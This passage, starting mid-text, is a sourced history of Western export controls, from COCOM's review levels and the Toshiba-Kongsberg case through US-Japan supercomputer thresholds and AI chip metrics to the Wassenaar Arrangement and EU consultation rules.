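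Europeans were angered mainly by American claims to control goods already abroad. In February 1986 the European Parliament urged member states to pass laws blocking such claims, modelled on a British act. It also proposed asking the European Court of Justice whether COCOM's rules were compatible with the European Community's founding treaty. Firms in COCOM countries often ignored the requirement to ask Washington before re-exporting, especially if a product had little American content. The panel thought the American rules did little good, because the United States was unlikely to stop a bad sale from a distance if the host government could not stop it on its own territory, and because the allies made equally advanced goods of their own.

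### Levels of review and the China Green Line

By the mid-1980s COCOM's industrial list sorted goods by technical performance, and the same entry could put a fast computer under one procedure and a slow one under another. There were three main levels:

| Level | What happened to a proposed sale |
|---|---|
| Full collective review | The sale needed every member's approval, after up to eight weeks for questions |
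| Favourable consideration | Members examined the case but expected to approve it if it met conditions set out in the list, for example on the user and the use |
| National discretion with notice | The government decided alone, and either told COCOM 30 days before shipment or reported statistics each month afterwards |

Members could also approve a particular make and model once. They had 45 days to decide, and after approval, sales of it required only a report or were not controlled.

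About half the goods on the industrial list fell under national discretion, according to *The Toshiba-Kongsberg Incident* (Wrubel, 1989). A British minister told Parliament that members also decided by unanimous agreement which goods these were (Hansard, 1984). COCOM therefore combined joint review of the most sensitive sales with something close to notice after the fact for the rest, and any member could veto a change to the boundary between them.

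At the end of 1985, COCOM moved that boundary for China by letting members license more powerful equipment at their own discretion, up to a set technical limit in each of 27 categories. This limit became known as the China Green Line. The change reversed the China differential of the 1950s. A member acting on its own could now approve the sale to China of a machine just under the limit, while the no-exceptions policy could block the sale of the same machine to the Soviet Union. COCOM survived the change, despite the earlier West German fears. The United States tightened its own licensing for China after the killings around Tiananmen Square in June 1989.

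Exports to China also revived the old suspicion about commercial motives. By 1987 the United States was submitting a majority of all exception requests, and most of its recent requests were for China. Foreigners often saw this as an attempt to get into the market first. The National Academies panel looked for evidence of this on its visits to Europe and Asia and found none. It did find that smaller governments, which lacked technical experts, asked their own industries to help assess other countries' requests. This could raise similar suspicions, because companies could still learn something about a competitor's sale after officials had removed confidential details.

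### Toshiba and Kongsberg

The best-known breach of COCOM's rules began in 1979 or early 1980, when a Soviet trading organisation asked Wako Koeki, a small Japanese firm with an office in Moscow, to find a supplier of large milling machines. Wako Koeki brought in Toshiba Machine, a subsidiary of the electronics group Toshiba. The Soviet buyers wanted the machines' electronic controllers to come from Kongsberg Våpenfabrikk, a Norwegian state-owned arms maker. Wicken's (1988) study for the Norwegian Institute for Defence Studies, *Stille propell i storpolitisk storm*, reports that the buyers also told both companies the equipment had to be better than COCOM allowed.

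Toshiba Machine agreed to supply four machines for about $17 million, and Kongsberg signed its part of the deal, worth about $2 million, in April 1981. Each machine was two storeys high and could shape a ship's propeller up to 11 metres across. It could control nine axes at once, which allowed it to cut very complex curves. The companies delivered the machines to the Baltic shipyard in Leningrad in 1983 and 1984. Toshiba Machine also sold the Soviet Union four smaller five-axis machines for $10.7 million, without Kongsberg.

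COCOM's rules allowed the sale of two-axis controllers, and governments could license three-axis controllers themselves. Both companies therefore declared their controllers as two-axis. Toshiba Machine told Japan's trade ministry, MITI, that it was exporting a simpler model for an electricity utility in Leningrad. Kongsberg gave the Norwegian trade ministry a similar account of its controllers, and its employees restored the banned capability once the equipment reached the shipyard, according to The Christian Science Monitor. Toshiba Machine called the second batch "drilling machines". MITI approved both exports without question, although the model named in the first application did not appear in Toshiba's sales brochures. Wrubel cites Japanese press reports that MITI staff had advised the company on how to get round the rules.

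Because of the false declarations, the machines received the lowest level of COCOM review instead of the highest. Neither government asked for an exception, so the other members had nothing to examine or veto. Joint review relies on the descriptions that governments submit, and these were false before they reached the first ministry. In early 1987 Norway's trade ministry rechecked Kongsberg's applications, knowing what the Americans suspected, and still found nothing in the company's papers to suggest a breach. Sending the same papers to more than a dozen other governments would probably not have helped much. An engineer inspecting the machines might have caught the deception, but neither country's customs service had the means to inspect such exports.

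The people involved had reasons not to take the rules seriously. Kongsberg's computer division was close to bankruptcy, and many Norwegian engineers regarded COCOM as a tool of American trade policy. Breaking COCOM's rules was not itself a crime in Norway. Some Toshiba employees justified the sale by saying that other countries were cheating too.

Wicken, drawing on the Norwegian police report, counts 141 Kongsberg controllers sold to the Soviet Union. He judges that 17 of them gave Soviet industry more than COCOM would have accepted. The 17 included four for the Toshiba machines and ten five-axis controllers for machines from a French company.

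### Discovery and penalties

COCOM learned of the sale in December 1985, when Hitori Kumagai, who had run Wako Koeki's Moscow office, described the deal in a letter to the committee. He had lost his job and, by Japanese accounts, had tried to get money for keeping quiet. Pentagon officials said instead that a series of clues had led them to the sale. King's College London's *The Toshiba-Kongsberg case* (2014) suggests that the discovery may have had more than one cause. COCOM's review procedure played no part in either account.

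The Japanese and Norwegian governments were slow to react. COCOM passed the accusation to Japan that same month, but Japan did not begin a full investigation until more than a year later, after the American defence secretary had contacted his Japanese counterpart. Norwegian officials heard about Kongsberg in January 1987 and were sceptical, because earlier American accusations against Norwegian firms had come to nothing. The public learned of the case from a Detroit newspaper in April.

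Japan barred Toshiba Machine from exporting to communist countries for a year. The parent company's chairman and president both resigned, although no evidence showed that they had known of the sale. A Tokyo court later convicted Toshiba Machine and two of its executives, but only for supplying parts and software. The Los Angeles Times' *Toshiba Unit, 2 Executives Guilty in Export Case* reported that the three-year limit for prosecuting the sale of the machines themselves had already passed. Norway closed Kongsberg's trading company and charged its British sales manager with giving false information to the ministry.

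Both countries then strengthened their systems. Japan raised the maximum prison sentence from three years to five and promised to increase its export control staff from 40 to 80 (Los Angeles Times (1987)). Norway, which had six licensing officials, proposed to hire more and to extend its time limit for prosecution from two years to ten. American officials criticised Japan for leaving licensing to a single ministry whose main business was promoting exports. One told The Christian Science Monitor that a good system needs commercial, security and foreign policy agencies "doing battle" with one another. Such disagreement among agencies in Washington had also been a major cause of delay in COCOM.

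Congress wanted to punish the companies itself. Some members smashed Toshiba radios with sledgehammers outside the Capitol, and the Senate voted to ban imports from both corporate groups for at least two years. The Reagan administration objected that partners might lose interest in COCOM if the United States alone punished breaches. American computer makers lobbied against the ban because they depended on Toshiba parts. A version of the Senate's ban still became law in the 1988 trade act.

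### How much damage the sale did

A Pentagon official estimated that the machines had advanced Soviet propeller development by seven to ten years, and that the United States would have to spend $25 billion to $30 billion on anti-submarine warfare over the next 15 to 20 years to make up for it. Other estimates ranged from $1 billion to $100 billion, so none of them deserves much confidence.

Wicken gives several reasons to doubt the larger claims. Soviet submarines had been getting quieter since the 1960s through many small improvements, and most of the noise from nuclear submarines probably came from their onboard machinery. Norwegian and American experts thought Soviet workers could already finish a quiet propeller by hand, though slowly. On this view, the machines mainly helped the Soviet navy make more good propellers, faster. Two of the new submarine classes Wicken lists, Oscar and Kilo,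 appeared in 1981 and 1982, before the first machine arrived, which is also evidence against a single cause.

The sale still had some military value. Employees who visited the shipyard said they had seen a machine cutting a "very twisted propeller" of a kind suited to quiet submarines. The Soviet fleet had about 300 submarines, so faster production would have been of considerable value. Navies keep noise measurements secret, so Wicken worked mostly from published sources and his account cannot establish the size of the effect. He also argues that Pentagon officials publicised the case to defend strict export controls when Congress was considering loosening them. If so, they had some success, since the Multinational Monitor (1987) reported that the National Academies study had energised the reformers that year before the Toshiba case set them back.

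### Common standards and suppliers outside COCOM

The Toshiba case had shown that one member's weak licensing could undo the controls of all the others. In January 1988 COCOM set up a working group on a common standard for licensing and enforcement. The group listed what an effective national system should contain, and each member submitted an analysis of its own system. In June 1990 the members promised to meet the whole standard by April 1991. They insisted that their systems had to be equally effective but not identical. The National Academies observed in 1991 that this made it hard to say that any particular system fell short. In return for better enforcement, members planned to drop most licences for trade among themselves.

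A common standard inside COCOM could not stop sales by countries outside it. South Korea, Singapore and Taiwan were learning to make goods on the list, and Western companies were moving factories there. From 1984 COCOM members asked such countries to meet five requirements:

1. Issue import certificates, in which the importing government takes responsibility for goods from COCOM countries, and confirm delivery.
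2. Control the re-export of those goods.
3. Control exports of similar goods that the country makes itself.
4. Help with checks on buyers before licensing and after shipment.
5. Cooperate in enforcement, including in free-trade zones and on goods in transit.

The third was the hardest to obtain, because it required a government to give up its own companies' sales for an embargo it had not joined. European neutrals mostly agreed to protect goods that came from COCOM countries and left their own products uncontrolled. Switzerland and Finland cooperated without a formal agreement. Singapore and South Korea signed agreements with the United States in 1987, but the South Korean parliament did not ratify its agreement until 1989.

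The main reward for cooperating was easier access to American goods, but a country could get most of that access without cooperating. The National Academies' *Elements of a New Response* (1991) reports that in 1989 the United States approved 4,960 applications for exports to Taiwan, which had no agreement, and refused 12. For Singapore it approved 1,294 and refused three. The approval rate was 99.8% for both, although decisions took an average of 17 working days for Taiwan and ten for Singapore. The study called the American threat to restrict sales "hollow" because American exporters needed these markets and the buyers had other suppliers.

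Cooperating countries also had no vote. They could not take part in list reviews, and they had to send their exception requests through a member. The panel expected them to become less willing to submit valuable exports to a group in which they had no say. It proposed letting fully cooperating countries contribute as observers or new members.

### What the National Academies found

The 1987 panel called COCOM "a reasonably effective, albeit imperfect, instrument of control". It thought the recent list review and the members' commitment had made COCOM much more reliable than a few years earlier. Its main criticism was that the list was too long to enforce. As one remedy, the panel proposed keeping the unanimity rule for adding items but letting members remove an item over one government's objection. Otherwise, it argued, governments would claim to support controls they no longer believed in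 and enforce them laxly.

The panel studied five allied systems in detail and interviewed officials and executives in Europe and Asia. These methods were better suited to finding out how governments applied the rules and what they thought of one another than to finding sales that companies had hidden. The panel reported before the Toshiba case became public, and by then all eight machines had been in Leningrad for more than two years. Its confidence in COCOM is therefore better evidence of the members' commitment than of how much technology was getting through.

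In the first half of 1990, the second panel's delegations visited five West European countries, five places in Asia, and Canada. The National Academies' *Panel Foreign Fact-Finding Mission Reports* (1991) summarizes their unofficial conversations from the delegates' notes. American embassy staff generally stayed out of the meetings with industry, which may have made companies more candid. The State Department refused the panel access to the agreements with countries outside COCOM, so the panel inferred the agreements' weaknesses from what officials said.

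The 1991 study concluded that controls the United States imposed alone for foreign policy reasons had seriously harmed American companies whose rivals faced no such limits. A British electronics trade group told the panel that many firms avoided working with American companies for fear that US policy would change. Such conversations show why firms were looking elsewhere, but they don't measure how much business moved.

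The panel wanted COCOM to continue, but to approve exports by default instead of embargoing them. It also wanted the committee to allow civilian sales to the Soviet Union and Eastern Europe if somebody could verify how the buyer used the goods. Inspectors might come from member governments, COCOM itself or private companies. British officials had already told the panel that such checks would have to continue for the lifetime of the equipment and would cost too much. They also feared that inspections would extend the reach of American law.

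### The core list and the closure

Communist governments fell across Eastern Europe in 1989. On 1 May 1990 the United States proposed replacing COCOM's industrial list with a much shorter "core list" of goods that still mattered militarily. The members agreed in June, removed 30 entries at once and planned to finish the new list by spring 1991. They also agreed on lighter treatment for Poland, Hungary and Czechoslovakia.

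Almost nobody the National Academies delegation met in Europe that spring wanted to abolish export controls, but few still thought a Soviet invasion of Western Europe was credible. Many wanted to help Mikhail Gorbachev, the Soviet leader, rebuild the Soviet economy, and saw the East as a market. A French official said Soviet military capabilities had not shrunk but Soviet intentions had become less threatening.

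The disagreement was clear in telecommunications. Europeans wanted to sell the Soviet Union modern networks, but American intelligence agencies objected to fibre-optic cable because it would have made Soviet communications harder to intercept. The French official understood the objection but replied that COCOM did not exist to help collect intelligence.

Britain still wanted unanimity, arguing that only consensus kept competition fair. The French official also supported consensus but doubted that COCOM could really change if one government could block the other 16.

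Accounts of COCOM's decline differ. Wrubel, writing just after the Toshiba case, considered deliberate evasion by members the most serious threat to COCOM. Wicken points to the rules' lack of legitimacy among the engineers and salespeople who had to obey them. The National Academies' 1991 study put more weight on the shrinking Soviet threat and on new suppliers. The loss of a common adversary explains the timing better than evasion or resentment, which had been present for decades without ending COCOM. The 1991 study also attributed COCOM's relative success to its narrow focus on an agreed group of target countries. New suppliers would have weakened the embargo anyway, but more slowly.

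Governments had also begun to coordinate other export controls without joint review. In 1987 seven of them founded the Missile Technology Control Regime, whose members promised not to undercut one another's licence refusals but each made their own licensing decisions. France told the 1990 delegation that it saw no need to extend COCOM's responsibilities to this area.

The Soviet Union broke up in December 1991. Two years later COCOM's members agreed to end the committee, and it closed on 31 March 1994. The members kept using its control lists under their own laws while they negotiated a successor, but they could no longer veto each other's sales.

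## Supercomputers from 1984: a separate agreement between the main suppliers

COCOM reviewed sales to communist countries, so it did not cover supercomputers sold to India, Israel or Pakistan, none of which had signed the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. Supercomputers, which were much faster than the ordinary computers of their time, could simulate a nuclear explosion or a missile's flight, so weapons designers wanted them to replace some physical tests. The American company Cray Research began selling supercomputers in the mid-1970s, and Japanese firms could make them by the early 1980s. In 1984 the United States and Japan agreed to coordinate sales to other countries. *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy* (McLoughlin and Fergusson, 2006), a report for the US Congress, calls this the first international attempt to control supercomputers specifically to prevent the spread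 of weapons. The report adds that simulations rely on data from real nuclear tests, so the machines were most useful to countries that had already tested.

### What the two governments agreed

The arrangement began informally. According to Johnston's *U.S. Export Control Policy in the High Performance Computer Sector* (1998), it covered exports to every country except the United States, Japan and Canada. A working group led by the U.S. Commerce Department negotiated with manufacturers under informal guidelines, and Japan set up a similar system.

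After talks with Japan in June 1991, the White House described the terms more fully in Fitzwater (1991), *Statement by Press Secretary Fitzwater on Supercomputer Export Controls*. The two governments defined a supercomputer by a performance threshold and simplified exports to friendly countries, where American companies made most of their sales. Buyers in countries that posed a security or proliferation concern had to accept strict safeguards against misuse, and some would get no licence. The United States and Japan would consult each other before each export to such a country.

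The two governments consulted each other on every sensitive sale before deciding whether to allow it. This was broader than the Australia Group's no-undercut rule, which requires consultation only on sales the partner has already refused. But the White House statement gave neither government a right to block the other's sales, and Johnston and McLoughlin and Fergusson don't mention such a right either.

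The safeguards were much tougher than the signed statements that COCOM members collected from buyers. *Revisions to the Export Administration Regulations* (1996), from the Bureau of Export Administration (later BIS), lists 36 conditions from which American officials could choose. The buyer signed a security plan, which its government certified. Guards might have to watch the computer around the clock, inspect programs and stop a suspicious run. The manufacturer might have to do all the maintenance and keep its own staff on site. An independent consultant could audit the computer's use every quarter at the buyer's expense, and American officials could inspect it at short notice. Banks and insurers usually faced fewer conditions. Japan's requirements may have differed from this American list.

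Such supervision was practical because early supercomputers were large, few in number and dependent on constant help from the manufacturer. For the same reasons, Johnston considers the system to have been effective until the mid to late 1980s. The United States still requires a security plan for exports of high-performance computers, according to a copy of its rules that the website CustomsMobile checked in August 2026.

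### How officials measured computing power

From 1991 the threshold was in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS). Officials calculated a computer's rating from its design, without running it. For each part of the machine that did arithmetic, the basic formula was:

Theoretical performance = R × (1/3 + word length/96)

R is the part's calculating rate in millions of operations per second, and word length is the number of bits (binary digits) in the numbers it handles. The second factor is 1 for 64-bit numbers and 2/3 for 32-bit numbers. For a part that handled only whole numbers, R was 1 divided by three times the number of microseconds an addition took. If an addition took 0.01 microseconds, R was about 33, so the part scored 33 MTOPS with 64-bit numbers and 22 with 32-bit numbers. A further step combined the scores of all the parts.

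The main thresholds were as follows. The first two are in MFLOPS, or millions of floating-point operations (calculations on numbers with fractional parts) per second.

| Date | Threshold | What it applied to |
|---|---|---|
| 1988 | 160 MFLOPS | Definition of a supercomputer in US trade law |
| 1990 | 100, 150 and 300 MFLOPS | US controls on three groups of countries |
| June 1991 | 195 MTOPS | US-Japanese definition of a supercomputer |
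| February 1994 | 1,500 MTOPS | The same definition, revised |
| January 1996 | 7,000 MTOPS | US licences for civilian buyers in Russia, China and similar destinations |
| February 2000 | 12,300 MTOPS | The same buyers |
| January 2001 | 85,000 MTOPS | All buyers in those countries |
| March 2002 | 190,000 MTOPS | All buyers in those countries |

The threshold's purpose changed over time, so the rows are not strictly comparable. But from 1991 to 2002 the threshold rose nearly a thousandfold, doubling about every 13 months.

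Much of the increase came about because ordinary computers became faster. Engineers designed the F-22 fighter with a Cray supercomputer rated at 958 MTOPS, almost five times the 1991 threshold. By 2004 most new desktop computers scored between 6,000 and 12,000. A single Intel Itanium processor scored 6,500, more than four times the 1994 threshold for a supercomputer. A popular server with 32 of these processors scored 190,000, and McLoughlin and Fergusson cite reports that the Itanium prompted the 2002 increase in the threshold to that level.

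The Cray was as useful for designing a fighter in 2004 as when engineers first used it, but the threshold became outdated because by then foreign buyers could get the same computing power elsewhere. GAO criticised the US government for raising thresholds based on what was available without stating which military uses it wanted to prevent.

Governments also had to predict when a computer would become too common to control. For the 1996 rule, American officials expected machines of up to 7,000 MTOPS to be widely available within two years. They drew on *Building on the Basics* (Goodman, Wolcott and Burkhart, 1995), a study for the Commerce and Defense departments. The Wisconsin Project, a group that campaigns against the spread of nuclear weapons, objected in *Helping Others Build the Bomb* (1998) that such machines were still not common, and that GAO had found the study had too little empirical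 evidence. The 2004 desktops suggest that the prediction was wrong by several years at most, though a few years matter if the purpose of a control is delay.

### Japan resists a higher threshold

In September 1993 the Clinton administration announced that it would raise the supercomputer threshold from 195 to 2,000 MTOPS. The rule that followed, the Bureau of Export Administration's *Computers* (1994), set it at 1,500. The bureau said it had agreed on 1,500 with its partner in the arrangement and was still seeking 2,000. McLoughlin and Fergusson attribute the lower number to Japanese protests. Johnston credits the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, which lobbied against the increase. Both may be right, since the agency could have used Japan's objections to support its case.

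In 1995 the administration wanted a much larger increase, but Japan was holding out. This reversed the usual pattern in COCOM, because the United States was now the one seeking freer trade. The suspicion of commercial motives was reversed too. *Relaxation of Export Controls on Computers Will Go Ahead* (Odessey, 1995) reports that American companies complained Japan was stalling to protect its manufacturers from stronger American competitors.

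The Wisconsin Project's *Japan Should Refuse American Pressure to Decontrol Supercomputers* (1995), an article for a Japanese newspaper, quotes a State Department memo from July of that year that proposed ending the agreement unless Japan accepted a suitable threshold. The memo also questioned whether the controls would still be worth having if the new threshold were so high that "the U.S. holds a near monopoly in the marketplace". The article urged Japan to resist decontrol, so its author had reason to choose the most damaging passages, but later events were consistent with them.

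In December the Commerce Department announced that talks with Japan had ended successfully and that the new American policy would go ahead. Officials would not say whether Japan had accepted a new text or the two sides had settled the matter some other way. Japan had kept the American threshold below 2,000 MTOPS for about two years but could not prevent the change.

### Country tiers and the sale to Chelyabinsk-70

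The January 1996 rule dropped the term "supercomputer" and sorted countries into four tiers:

| Tier | Examples | When a US exporter needed a licence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Western Europe, Japan, Canada, Australia | Never, in ordinary cases |
| 2 | South Korea, Singapore, Poland, most of Latin America | Above 10,000 MTOPS |
| 3 | Russia, China, India, Pakistan, Israel | Above 2,000 MTOPS for military or weapons users, above 7,000 for anyone |
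| 4 | Iran, Iraq, Libya, North Korea | For nearly any computer, with refusal likely |

A country's tier could change. In 1999 the United States moved Brazil, Poland, Hungary and the Czech Republic to the first tier (Federal Register, 1999).

For computers between 2,000 and 7,000 MTOPS, exporters judged for themselves whether a buyer in Russia or China was civilian. If they believed it was, they did not have to apply for a licence.

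In 1996 Hewlett-Packard and IBM asked to sell computers to Russia's nuclear ministry, and the US government eventually refused both. In February 1997 the Russian minister, Viktor Mikhailov, announced that his ministry had obtained several computers from another American company, Silicon Graphics, without an American licence. The computers were for Chelyabinsk-70, a laboratory that designed nuclear weapons. Press reports put their performance at about 4,500 MTOPS, more than twice the limit for a military buyer but well within the limit for a civilian one.

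Silicon Graphics said it had not recognised the buyer and that Russian officials had described the purpose as environmental science. Its chief executive called the company "naïve". But the laboratory's own website mentioned its work on nuclear explosives, and a 1995 Commerce Department handbook for exporters listed it as a weapons design centre. By January 1998 the Justice Department was investigating the company.

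Sixteen IBM computers also reached Russia's other main weapons laboratory, Arzamas-16, despite the refusals. After two years of negotiations, Russia agreed to move them to a commercial computing centre, which opened in the same city in October 1999.

Consultation with Japan could not have prevented the Silicon Graphics sale, because the company never applied for a licence and the US government had no case to discuss. Toshiba Machine had given its government a false description of the product. In the Silicon Graphics case, an honest description of the buyer would have been enough to stop the sale, and officials could have looked the buyer up. Congress responded in November 1997 by taking the decision away from exporters. The Arms Control Association's *Supercomputer Export Controls Strengthened* (1997) reports that officials from several departments would have ten days to examine any unlicensed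 sale above 2,000 MTOPS to a tier 3 country.

The same law required officials to check how such buyers used the machines after delivery. By January 2002 about 700 checks were outstanding, some for computers no longer powerful enough to need a licence.

### Many small machines

The MTOPS threshold applied to a single computer, but a buyer could link several. GAO calculated that the Silicon Graphics machines, if clustered, could provide 9,000 or even 14,000 MTOPS. Either total would have exceeded the 7,000 limit for a civilian buyer in Russia, although each machine alone was below it.

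In June 1997 reports emerged that China had hundreds of American computers above the 2,000 limit. Chinese buyers had ordered machines rated at about 1,900 and then added circuit boards.

A cluster can replace one large computer for only some purposes. Suppose a buyer links ten machines of 1,900 MTOPS each. The total is 19,000 MTOPS, but the cluster gets close to that only if a problem divides into parts that rarely need one another's results. If the parts must exchange data constantly, the processors spend much of their time waiting. MTOPS ignored memory speed and the connections between machines, so it could not distinguish a good cluster from a poor one.

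American officials considered controlling network equipment instead, but other countries sold much of it cheaply. In April 2006 the United States replaced MTOPS with adjusted peak performance, a measure that the Wassenaar Arrangement had adopted the previous December. It counts additions and multiplications of 64-bit or larger numbers, weighted by 0.9 for vector processors, which apply one instruction to many numbers at once, and by 0.3 for others. According to the Federal Register's *Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance* (2006), the old formula had treated computers built from cheap, common processors too much like specialised machines of greater military value. The new formula still did not limit how many computers a buyer could connect.

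### The measures for AI chips

The American controls on AI chips measure the chip, not the computer. Since October 2023, a year after the first controls, they have used two formulas:

Total processing performance = 2 × (trillions of multiply-and-add steps per second) × (bit length)

Performance density = total processing performance ÷ (chip area in square millimetres)

The factor of 2 is included because each step involves a multiplication and an addition. The area includes only logic chips made with non-planar transistors. The strictest controls cover data-centre chips with a total processing performance of at least 4,800, or at least 1,600 if their performance density is at least 5.92. A second band of less powerful chips has faced lighter controls.

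Nvidia's A100, an AI chip from 2020, can perform 156 trillion multiply-and-add steps per second on 16-bit numbers. Its total processing performance is 2 × 156 × 16, or 4,992, just over the limit. The chip measures 826 square millimetres, so its density is 4,992 ÷ 826, or about 6.04, which meets the density test too.

The density test makes it harder to avoid the control by selling smaller chips. If a company divides the A100's design into three equal chips, each has a total processing performance of 1,664, far below 4,800. But each also has a third of the area, so the density is still 6.04 and all three remain under the strictest control. If the company divides the design into four, each chip scores 1,248 and neither test covers it, but the buyer needs four times as many chips and has to connect them.

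The density test, which had no equivalent in the MTOPS thresholds, reduces the problem of clustering but does not solve it. Companies train large AI models on thousands of linked chips, so a limit on each chip makes a large system harder and more expensive to build without setting a maximum size. The fixed threshold of 4,800 can also become outdated, as the MTOPS thresholds did. Nvidia's RTX 4090, a graphics card for computer games, has a total processing performance of about 5,285 and went on sale in 2022, before the United States adopted this formula.

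### How well consultation worked

The best evidence that the two suppliers jointly restricted sales comes from India. In 1990 Cray applied to sell a supercomputer there, and American officials took so long to review the application that the deal collapsed in 1993. By then India had built its own supercomputer and begun to market it in competition with Cray. American business groups treated the case as proof that controls drove customers away. Supporters of controls replied that the delay had slowed India's weapons work and that India would not have needed to build its own machine if it could have bought an equivalent one abroad.

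If they were right about the market, Japan did not take the order that the United States was holding up, which is what consultation was supposed to achieve. But Japan might have refused India anyway, since both governments said they wanted to stop the spread of nuclear weapons. American manufacturers complained that Japan enforced its guidelines loosely and let Japanese companies sell where American ones could not. Neither Johnston nor McLoughlin and Fergusson describe a sale that one government abandoned because the other objected, so it is hard to tell how much the consultations added to the restraint each government would have shown alone.

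Conditions for the arrangement were also unusually favourable. There were two main suppliers, so each knew whom to watch, and in the early years a secret sale was difficult because the buyer needed the manufacturer's continuing help. Japan also depended on the United States for its defence, which gave it another reason to cooperate. Success under these conditions is weak evidence that consultation would work among many suppliers of a product that buyers can install and run without the manufacturer's help.

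The dispute of 1995 is more informative, because the two governments' interests had diverged. The United States valued Japan's cooperation as long as Japanese companies could take sales that American companies gave up. At the higher performance levels, American manufacturers faced little Japanese competition, and the State Department memo treated this as a reason to reconsider the whole arrangement. Japan could then threaten to leave the arrangement, but not to sell the same machines to the customers the United States wanted to supply.

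## From 1996: the Wassenaar Arrangement, EU rules and notification in place of review

In November 1993, before closing COCOM, its 17 members agreed to replace it with a new arrangement, provisionally called the "New Forum". They brought in six countries that had cooperated with COCOM without joining, including Sweden and Switzerland. Russia, Poland, Hungary, the Czech Republic and Slovakia followed in September 1995. That December the governments reached agreement in Wassenaar, a suburb of The Hague. According to the Wassenaar Arrangement's *About Us*, they suspended their first plenary meeting in April 1996 because they could not agree on everything. They finished it in July with 33 founding members.

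The Arrangement's site now lists 42 members. Casey's report for Congress gives 48, but the site's figure is better because the site names every country. Twenty-six of the 42 belong to the European Union, every EU state except Cyprus. The United States, Japan, South Korea and Britain are members, and so is Russia, but China and Taiwan are not.

### What members control and report

Members promise to control everything on two common lists, one of munitions and one of dual-use items. The dual-use list has nine categories, including electronics and computers. Some of its items are also on a Sensitive List, and some of those are on a Very Sensitive List. Each government decides alone whether to license a sale. The founding text rules out directing the arrangement against any state or group of states, whereas COCOM had a fixed set of target countries.

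COCOM required every member's agreement to change its lists, as Wassenaar does, but the two differ on individual sales. If COCOM's members disagreed about a sale of an embargoed item, the embargo stood. Wassenaar's members do not vote on sales. A member can keep an item off the common list or prevent its removal, but it cannot stop another member from exporting the item or controlling it under national law.

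In place of review, members send each other notices, and how much they report depends on the list:

| Part of the dual-use list | Refused licences | Approved licences |
|---|---|---|
| Basic items | Totals, twice a year | No regular report |
| Sensitive and Very Sensitive Lists | Each refusal, within 60 days | Totals, twice a year, plus a notice within 60 days if a partner refused an essentially identical sale in the past three years |

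These duties apply only to sales to non-members. Members must therefore report a refusal to sell a sensitive machine to a Chinese company, but not to a Russian one, because Russia is a member. Members keep the information they exchange confidential.

In the earlier example of two suppliers who meet many times, each could deter the other's sales only if it found out about them. Wassenaar provides only some of this information. A government can learn from a half-yearly total that a partner licensed some lasers for a certain country, but not who bought them. It can ask about a particular sale through diplomatic channels if it already suspects there was one.

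### What happens after a refusal

Suppose that on 1 March Sweden refuses a licence to export a laser on the Sensitive List to a company in a non-member country. Sweden has until 30 April to tell the other members about the refusal. The company then orders a similar laser from a Canadian manufacturer.

After Sweden's refusal, Canada may also refuse the sale, ask Sweden for its reasons, or approve it. The Wassenaar Arrangement's text does not oblige a country to refuse a transfer because a partner has refused a similar one. If Canada approves the sale on 1 May, it has until 30 June to notify the other participating states, and by then the laser may be in use. Sweden can complain, but there is no procedure for reversing the decision.

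The company could also move faster. If it orders from Canada in March, Canada may approve the sale before Sweden's notice arrives.

For an item on the basic list, Canada would learn even less. Sweden would include the refusal in its next half-yearly report, whose suggested contents are the destination, item, quantity and reason, but not the buyer's name. Canada might therefore not recognise the buyer as its own customer. It also would not have to report its approval, because a footnote in the Wassenaar Arrangement (2012) text limits that duty to items on the two sensitive lists.

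According to Casey, a government must consult the member that refused an export before approving the same one. The founding text requires only notice after the approval.

A denial notification still has some value. Sweden's notice may be enough for Canada to refuse the sale if Canada would also consider it dangerous but knows nothing about the buyer, though the notice changes little if Canada understands the risk and wants the order anyway.

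### Consultation before a sale in the other regimes

The Nuclear Suppliers Group, the Australia Group and the Missile Technology Control Regime, all older than Wassenaar, coordinate controls on items for weapons of mass destruction. None of them has COCOM's veto, but all three expect more than Wassenaar does when a partner has refused a sale. The Australia Group expects a government considering the same sale to consult the partner that refused it first, and the Missile Technology Control Regime and, for dual-use items, the Nuclear Suppliers Group follow the same practice. The government considering the sale still makes the final decision.

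In the laser example, such a rule would have required Canada to hear Sweden's reasons before shipping the laser, but Canada could still have sold it.

Governments probably accept this more readily for nuclear or chemical weapons because few will defend a sale that might contribute to such a weapon. Many Wassenaar members, by contrast, export conventional arms, and the founding text acknowledges that states may acquire legitimate means of self-defence.

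### The European Union's rules

The European Union has gone further than any of these bodies. Its member states have a common control list and license exports nationally, but EU law tells them when to consult one another. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2021/821 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2021) distinguishes three situations:

| Situation | What the governments must do | Effect of an objection |
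|---|---|---|
| Another member state has refused an essentially identical sale | The licensing state consults the one that refused | Not binding, but a state that approves the sale must notify the others and explain why |
| The goods are in another member state | The licensing state consults that state, which normally has ten working days to object | Binding |
| Another member state believes the sale could harm its essential security interests | It can ask the licensing state to refuse or revoke the licence, and the two hold talks for up to ten working days | Not binding |

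Exports are "essentially identical" if the goods have much the same technical characteristics and are going to the same end user or consignee. Officials must therefore check a proposed export against their partners' refusals before approving it.

Suppose a French company applies in Paris for a licence to export a machine to India. If Germany has already refused to let a German firm sell the same kind of machine to the same buyer, France must consult Germany but can still grant the licence. If the machine is in a warehouse in Belgium, France must consult Belgium and can't grant the licence if Belgium objects.

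Belgium's right to object is joint licence review on a small scale, with a veto for one partner. It also avoids a fault of COCOM, where an undecided government held up the sale. If Belgium does not reply within the time limit, France can treat it as having no objection. Belgium can ask for more time in exceptional cases, up to 30 working days.

The veto, however, depends on where the goods are, not on how dangerous they are or who makes similar ones. Presumably this is because a state should not have to let goods leave its territory for a buyer it considers unsafe. The Netherlands therefore has no veto over a French sale of goods kept in France, even if Dutch companies have turned down the same customer. And since most dual-use goods move freely within the Union, an exporter who expects Belgium to object could move the machine to France before applying.

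Governments outside the EU would find it hard to copy even this limited veto, because an EU regulation is binding law in every member state and courts can enforce it. COCOM rested on a gentlemen's agreement, and Wassenaar's founding text leaves everything to national law and policy.

### American critics and the State Department's reply

Critics in Washington considered Wassenaar feeble compared with COCOM. The Washington Times (2000) ran a column accusing the Clinton administration of dismantling an effective system and replacing it with a "Potemkin initiative", meaning a façade. The following year the Senate Banking Committee called Wassenaar "the least effective" of the multilateral regimes, partly because it lacked a no-undercut rule.

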